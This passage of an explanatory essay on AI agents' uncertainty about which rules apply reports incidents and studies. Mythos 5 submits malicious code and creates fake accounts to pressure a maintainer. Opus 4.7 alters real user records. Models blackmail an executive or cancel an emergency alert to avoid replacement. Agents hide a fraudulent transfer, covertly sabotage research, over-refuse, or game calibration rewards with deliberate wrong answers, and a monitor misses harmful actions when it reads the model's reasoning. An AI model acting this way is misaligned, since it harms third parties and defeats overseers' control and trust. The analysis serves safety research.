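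A reminder of the rules also lost its effect quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The rule was equally clear in both cases, so a designer can't assume that an agent will keep applying a rule it has read.

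### A real target and a misread permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in an exercise involving a fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name and recognized that it was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and downloaded and altered user records. Anthropic reran the moment when the model found the company, adding different information.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
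|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model had already identified it as real. Evidence about permission made a large difference, so the main error was misreading the rules.

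Anthropic also asked Opus 4.7 for probabilities, which comes closer to measuring credences over rules. On average, the model gave a 27% probability that the system was built for the exercise, 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company. An expected-value agent with a 25% credence that it has no permission should go ahead only if the harm from acting without permission is less than three times the gain from acting with it. Opus 4.7 behaved more like an agent using the most-likely criterion, so better calibration would have helped only if it had changed which reading the model considered most likely.

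Those probabilities were not stable, however. In one exchange, the model put its chance of being authorized at 95%, then conceded that it had no authorization when asked who had granted it. It conceded this every time Anthropic asked. The model could apparently work out the correct answer, but in reruns of the original situation, it raised the question of authorization in its own reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

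### Where the comparison with overconfidence breaks down

The incidents can't show how well calibrated these models are, since they cover only seven runs, and Anthropic studied those runs because they went wrong. Measuring calibration would require many exercises, including ones in which the model was right to call its surroundings simulated. There is also no agreed figure for how confident the models should have been, given the evidence. The 79% for Mythos 5 is the share of outputs that looked real, not the probability that the system was real, and the outputs were not independent.

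A related incident gives further reason to doubt that mistaken beliefs explain everything. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

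Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. Better credences alone would not be enough to correct an agent that acts against its own stated beliefs.

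An agent's stated beliefs can also mislead the systems that monitor it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about half with it removed.

### When a model says the scenario is real

An earlier experiment compared how a model behaved when it said its situation was real with how it behaved when it said the situation was a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies where they managed email. In the main scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the only way to prevent the replacement.

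In one version, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. They ran this version 500 times.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| The situation was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |

The model took no position in the remaining 13.8%. It was more than eight times as likely to blackmail when it called the situation real.

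The later security tests showed the opposite pattern. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described at least part of its surroundings as fake. The patterns probably differ because a simulation implies different rules in each setting. In a security exercise, an agent is usually allowed to attack simulated targets. An evaluation doesn't give a model permission to blackmail anyone, and it may suggest to the model that someone is checking whether it will.

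Neither comparison shows that the belief caused the behaviour. The researchers did not choose which runs of Opus 4 would call the situation real, and something else in the model's reasoning may have affected both the statement and the action. In the security tests, the surroundings were in fact fake, so models that said so were correct. Both studies recorded what the models stated, which is weak evidence of how confident they were.

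### Conflicting instructions and explicit bans

The 2025 experiments also tested conflicting instructions. The researchers gave a model a goal, such as serving American interests, and then had the company change direction. In one scenario, a supposed rival that shared the model's original goal asked for confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in between 2% and 84% of runs, depending on which of eight goals it had. The rate was lowest when the model was told to put ethical principles first. With no conflict and no threat of replacement, the only misbehavior among the 16 models was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs.

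A model might resolve such a conflict by wrongly deciding that its original goal overrides the company's confidentiality rules, and some models did invent principles that permitted what they were about to do. But ambiguity can't explain all of the behaviour, because it continued despite explicit bans. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and a similar ban on disclosing confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75%.

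One extreme scenario included a check that models understood their instructions. The model could cancel an emergency alert for an executive trapped in a dangerous room, but its instructions allowed this only if it was certain the alert was false. Anthropic excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs when it had no conflict with the executive. Of the ten remaining models, Opus 4 still cancelled the alert in 65% of runs when the executive was about to replace it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%. Because these models almost always followed the rule when there was no conflict, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the cancellations. Anthropic calls the scenario extremely contrived and has since reported large improvements on the blackmail tests.

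### Complying too readily and intervening too readily

An agent can also err toward caution, by refusing a permitted request or acting against a user who has done nothing wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 responded to the same apparent fraud in very different ways. A founder closing his company asked the agent to tell investors how much money they would share. The files showed a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction to wait for her approval.

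In one run, the agent sent the notices, left the transfer out of a reply to an investor, and removed it from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors after the founder told it to stop.

The researchers also gave agents a research project that their instructions portrayed as ethically questionable. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Most other models that interfered told the team. These results measure behaviour, not confidence, and the researchers designed the scenarios to produce failures. Telling whether an agent recognizes fraud or simply distrusts founders would also require a matching scenario in which the board had approved the payment.

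Reporting only one kind of error can make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 storage jobs are forbidden. One agent refuses 90% of the forbidden jobs and 20% of the permitted ones, while another refuses 50% of the forbidden jobs and 2% of the permitted ones.

| Agent | Forbidden deletions | Permitted jobs refused | Total loss if the harm is 100 | Total loss if the harm is 50 |
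|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 190 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| Permissive | 25 | 19 | 2,690 | 1,440 |

The cautious agent breaks the rule a fifth as often, but which agent loses less depends on how much harm each violation does. Both rates together also help distinguish a change in caution from a change in knowledge. A more cautious agent refuses more jobs of both kinds, while one that has learned to recognize forbidden jobs better can refuse more of them without refusing more permitted ones.

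Developers face this trade-off in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for the first included tasks that the model could not legitimately complete, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. For the second, Anthropic removed these tasks, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

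### Does training a model to agree make it overconfident?

People can also give an agent false information about the rules. If a clerk wrongly says that deletion is allowed, a *sycophantic* agent, which tends to agree with its user, may accept this too readily. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to agree damages its calibration more generally.

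Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Sahoo gave the first no further training, trained the second on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and trained the third by reinforcement learning. The third model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. All three then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and Sahoo measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

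| Version | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trivia training | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Sycophantic training | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The increase of 0.006 was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not demonstrate the collapse named in the paper's title. It also does not rule out a larger effect from stronger training. Sahoo notes that before training, the model resisted the pressure to agree, correcting the wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts.

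The paper also suggests that sycophantic training leaves some miscalibration that a later correction cannot remove. After Sahoo fitted a correction on 200 questions, the error on the other 800 was 0.042 for the sycophantic version and 0.037 for the trivia version. But the error was higher, at 0.060, for the version with no further training, so the sycophantic training did not make the model harder to correct.

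Unlike most of the agent studies, this experiment measured confidence directly, but only in quiz answers. It did not test whether a model becomes too sure that an action is permitted when a user says it is, or whether the model then takes that action.

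## Correcting the credences

If an agent's credences are too extreme or too cautious, a developer can correct them through *recalibration*, which does not require retraining the agent. The developer collects cases that were not used in training, finds out which rule was true in each, and uses this to replace every probability the agent states with a corrected one.

Suppose the company checks 1,000 past storage jobs, in which the agent stated one of three credences in rule F.

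| Stated credence in F | Jobs | Jobs in which F was true | Corrected credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 10% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 40% | 50 | 22 | 44% |

An expected-value agent should ask a person when its credence in F is above 1.8%. Before the correction, it deletes the records in the 800 jobs where it states a credence of 1%. After the correction, it asks in those jobs, which yields 3.5 more per job, or 2,800 in total. In the other 200 jobs, it asks both before and after the correction.

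*Histogram binning* replaces each credence with the observed frequency in its group. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Here, multiplying by 0.64 and adding nothing gives almost the same corrections as the table. *Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting curve that never slopes downwards.

Binning can do harm when there are few cases. If the company had checked only 20 of the jobs rated 1%, there would have been a 36% chance that none were forbidden. In that case, binning would have changed the agent's credence from 1% to zero and removed F from its support. A simple precaution is to add one imaginary forbidden job and one imaginary permitted job to the count, which gives 1/22, or 4.5%.

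*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows why it helps to restrict the shape of the curve. If any remapping is allowed, no finite sample can show how much a decision maker could gain by correcting the probabilities. Allowing only curves that never slope downwards solves this problem, though ruling out sudden jumps does not. Isotonic regression then does nearly as well as the best such curve, whatever the decision maker's payoffs.

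### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train a system to state better probabilities in the first place by penalizing it with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the lowest average penalty when the stated probability equals the true one. One such rule, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Another, the *log score*, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

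The next table shows how much each rule adds to the average penalty when the warranted credence in F is 5%.

| Stated credence in F | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.094 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| One in a million | 0.0025 | 0.492 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a credence of 1% from one in a million, although an expected-value agent can lose thousands of times more with the smaller credence. The log score does distinguish them, and becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to something that happens.

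This harshness is a problem when a model also chooses what to answer. Developers usually reward a language model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from this reward. If a model accurately states its probability p of being right, its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so it always does better by choosing an answer that is more likely to be correct.

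Ordinary training on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the text needed to answer them, left a 7-billion-parameter model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. Training with the new reward left an ECE of 0.03, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. On six other sets of questions, the new reward lowered the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is negative when p is below about 0.65, so the model would do better on those questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero, for a reward of about 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier score has the same effect when p is below one half.

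Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to exploit such rewards. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions similar to those Damani and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
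| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the last two rewards, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, as expected if the model was selectively giving wrong answers. Giving the log score about a fifth of the weight prevented the problem. In theory, that reward still favours wrong answers when the chance of being right is below 1 in 203, but a developer can prevent this by clipping extreme confidences.

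Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence by different amounts, even when the errors are the same size. Under all of these rewards, a model earns the most by reporting its confidence honestly.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient towards overconfidence ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
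| Strict towards overconfidence ("Brier-log hybrid") | 0.047 | 0.130 |

A perfectly trained model would state 70% under all three rewards, so the differences between them matter only because training is imperfect. After training on mathematics problems, the model rewarded for correctness alone was the most overconfident. The model trained with a reward very lenient towards overconfidence was slightly less overconfident, and those trained with the Brier and strict rewards were well calibrated. Other datasets and models mostly showed the same trend. A developer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence could therefore choose the strict reward, though these models were judging their own answers, not which rules applied to them.

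### Cases that share a score

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, separate the payoff lost through miscalibration from the payoff lost because different cases share one score. Recalibration can remove only the first loss. They prove that correcting the scores and then applying the usual switching point is the best possible use of the scores alone. If the corrected credences rise with the stated ones, moving the switching point instead works equally well. For example, the storage agent could keep its stated credences and ask whenever they are above about 0.2%.

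In the earlier example, all the forbidden jobs involve the legal department's folder. An agent that can't ask and states 5% every time deletes all the records and earns 4.5 per job, while an agent that took account of the folder would earn 9.5. Recalibration can't recover the difference of 5 per job, because it changes every 5% to the same number.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits on this loss from the variance V of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. If the average probability c is below the switching point t, and U is the gain from a permitted action plus the harm from a forbidden one, then

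U · [V − c(t − c)] ≤ loss ≤ (U/2) · [√(V + (t − c)²) − (t − c)].

A negative lower limit counts as zero. For the legal folder, U is 110, c is 0.05, t is 1/11 and V is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the loss must be between 5.0 and 9.9. The actual loss is the smallest possible for that variance.

A test of these ideas on hate-speech detection used six language models, 14 datasets and 11 weightings of missed hate speech against removed harmless posts. Expected calibration error (ECE) was a poor guide to how much recalibration would help, since many errors did not move a probability across the point where the decision changes. Isotonic regression, one of the simplest methods, improved decisions more than four other recalibration methods. Retraining part of the model or adding a second model often did better, because these methods could separate cases that had shared a score. But they needed far more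 computation, up to 10 million times as much for one of them.

A missing specification, such as the rule that allows deletion only after a backup, is harder to repair. If past cases show that deletion is forbidden more often than the agent expects, recalibration can make the agent more cautious. But the agent cannot learn from recalibration that deletion is allowed after a backup.

### Overestimated chances of success

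A similar problem affects *process reward models*, which score partly finished solutions. Developers often read the score as the probability that a language model will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that even leading process reward models often overestimate that probability, especially for weak language models and hard problems. The score doesn't depend on which language model will finish the solution, so a strong model and a weak one get the same score for the same partial solution.

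To correct this, the researchers had language models finish each partial solution many times and recorded how often they succeeded. They then used 500 mathematics problems to retrain the last layer of the process reward model to predict this success rate. The next table shows the retrained model's ECE on similar problems and on harder ones from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Language model | Similar problems, before | After | Competition problems, before | After |
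|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The 0.004 is less impressive than it looks because the small Llama model solved only 0.4% of the competition problems, so scoring every problem near zero would have been well calibrated. But the improvement for the stronger models is large. Standard remapping methods generally did worse on the competition problems because they apply the same correction to every case with the same score.

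A program that uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate will generate too few if the score is too high. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 7 when p is 50% and 90 when p is 5%. With uncorrected scores, the program usually stopped after one attempt, and the small Llama model solved 22.8% of the similar problems, compared with 47.6% when the program always generated 64 attempts.

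For the corrected version, Park and colleagues used a low estimate of p, meant to be below the true value about 90% of the time. An average estimate would have been too high for many problems, and the program would have stopped too early on those. With the low estimate, the program needed 64% as many attempts, and the model solved 46.2%.

### Choosing which cases to check

Recalibration works only if the cases used to check the agent's confidence resemble the ones in which it will act. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a language model judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories developers used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

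Training against a judge makes the mismatch worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will reach, not just on the responses used to build it. In the earlier example of an agent that drafts many plans, one plan in 1,000 was destructive but scored above every harmless one. If the company checked 100 random plans, it would have a 9.5% chance of seeing a destructive one, but if it checked ten plans that were each the highest-scoring in a separate batch of 1,000, it would almost certainly see several.

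Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study how to choose the responses that experts check. They prove that the loss from training on a corrected judge is at most

(1/2β) · C · Var(remaining error),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and the variance is over the distribution from which the checked responses come. C measures how badly the checked responses cover the ones that training might favour. It is the largest ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability of being checked, taken over the possible trained models between the one the corrected judge would produce and the one the true reward would produce. If training could make a response common but experts almost never see it, C is very large.

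*Envelope sampling* starts from a model trained on the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to responses that this model rarely produces. Sampling from the original model misses errors that are rare before training. Sampling from the trained model without the extra weight finds those errors, but can miss good responses that the judge underrates, because training has made them rare. The extra weight is meant to catch both.

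In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored the notes rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented blood pressures and other vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for a medical expert and assessed eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions to correct its errors. The researchers then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge.

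| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Eight from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both corrected judges led to more complete notes, so a developer who looked only at completeness would have missed the difference.

The other experiment used trivia questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief. The original model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimising for it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 checks on answers from the original model, but only 2.1% after 256 checks on envelope samples. The researchers calculated the exact effect of training instead of training a model, so this experiment isolates the effect of which answers were checked.

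The benefit in these experiments came mostly from checking what optimisation produces. Samples from the trained model worked in both, even without the extra weighting. The weighting did better when the judge overrated several kinds of rare response by different amounts. The theory assumes that the judge's ratings are within a known distance of the truth, which developers usually can't verify.

A judge corrected in advance can still work during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, corrected their company's judge with 1,024 labelled mathematics answers from other models, then used it to train a small language model for 100 steps. On the answers produced during training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, about half that of a judge built on the same language model in the usual way. The small model improved as much as one trained with the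 answer key. But the judge's confidence was least reliable on problems the small model had mostly failed before training. It gave answers to those problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were.

### Putting a floor under neglected rules

A designer who doubts the credences can also change how the agent uses them, for example by setting a floor. A floor raises any credence below a chosen value to that value and takes the difference from the favoured rule. With a 2% floor on F, the overconfident storage agent calculates that deleting is worth 10 − 110 × 0.02 = 7.8 and asking is worth 8, so it asks and earns 3.5 more per job. With a 1.5% floor, it would still delete.

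A floor also limits losses from extreme overconfidence. If the agent can only delete or leave the records and the warranted credence in F is 5%, a 2% floor limits its loss from deleting to 15 per job, however large the harm and however small its original credence. Without the floor, the limit for a credence of 0.1% was 490.

However, a floor makes the agent underconfident about rules that really are improbable. For temporary files, where the warranted credence in F is 0.5%, the 2% floor makes the agent ask needlessly and lose 1.45 per job. The total loss grows if the designer adds floors for many implausible rules. Suppose the agent considers a list of strange prohibitions on deletion, each with a harm of 100, and the chance that any of them applies is really 0.1%.

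| Prohibitions with a 2% floor | Combined credence | Calculated value of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10% | −1 |
| 10 | 20% | −12 |
| 50 | 100% | −100 |

Deleting is actually worth 9.89. With one floor, the agent asks before deleting, which loses 1.89 of that value. With five, it also refuses to delete when nobody is available to ask, and in that case it loses the whole 9.89. Ten floors give it a credence of 20%, the same as the underconfident agent's, and fifty leave no credence for the rule that permits deletion.

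A shared floor keeps a longer list of neglected rules from making the agent more cautious overall. The designer sets aside 2% of the agent's credence for all the neglected rules together and divides it among them. The division still matters if the rules forbid different actions. For instance, a rule against contacting staff lowers the value of asking, so the agent's choice depends on how much of the 2% that rule receives.

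### Planning for a set of credences

An agent can consider every credence near the stated one, rather than correct it to a single new value, and choose the action whose worst expected payoff across them is highest. CVaR does this with a set containing every credence up to 1/α times the stated one. The shape of the set matters most for very small credences. If the odds on F could be at most five times what the agent states, a credence of 1% rises to 4.8% in the worst case and the agent asks, but one in a million rises only to five in a million and the agent deletes. If F's credence could be at most two percentage points higher than stated, the agent asks in both cases, much as it would with a 2% floor.

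Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, derive the set from what is known about the agent's calibration. Suppose the agent states 1% in half of its jobs and 9% in the rest, and the company knows only that the overall average of 5% is correct. F might be true in 10% of the jobs rated 1% and in none of the others. An agent that trusted its credences would delete in the jobs rated 1% and ask in the rest. It would expect to earn 8.45 on average but might earn only 3.5, whereas asking in every job guarantees 8.

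If the company also knows that the credences are right on average both among the jobs where the agent deletes and among those where it asks, the agent can safely trust them and earn its 8.45. This property is called *decision calibration*. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when forecasts have it, trusting them is the best worst-case policy, for any number of possible outcomes. Achieving decision calibration also takes far less data than calibrating every combination of probabilities. In tests on two datasets, a policy built for a weaker guarantee did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in ways the guarantee still allowed, and only slightly worse when conditions stayed the same.

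Floors and sets of credences help only with rules that the designer has listed. A designer can add an entry for "some other prohibition", but still has to decide which actions it forbids and how much harm a violation would do. For the storage agent, the designer could reasonably assume that an unknown rule is more likely to forbid deleting records than keeping them, because a deletion can't be undone.
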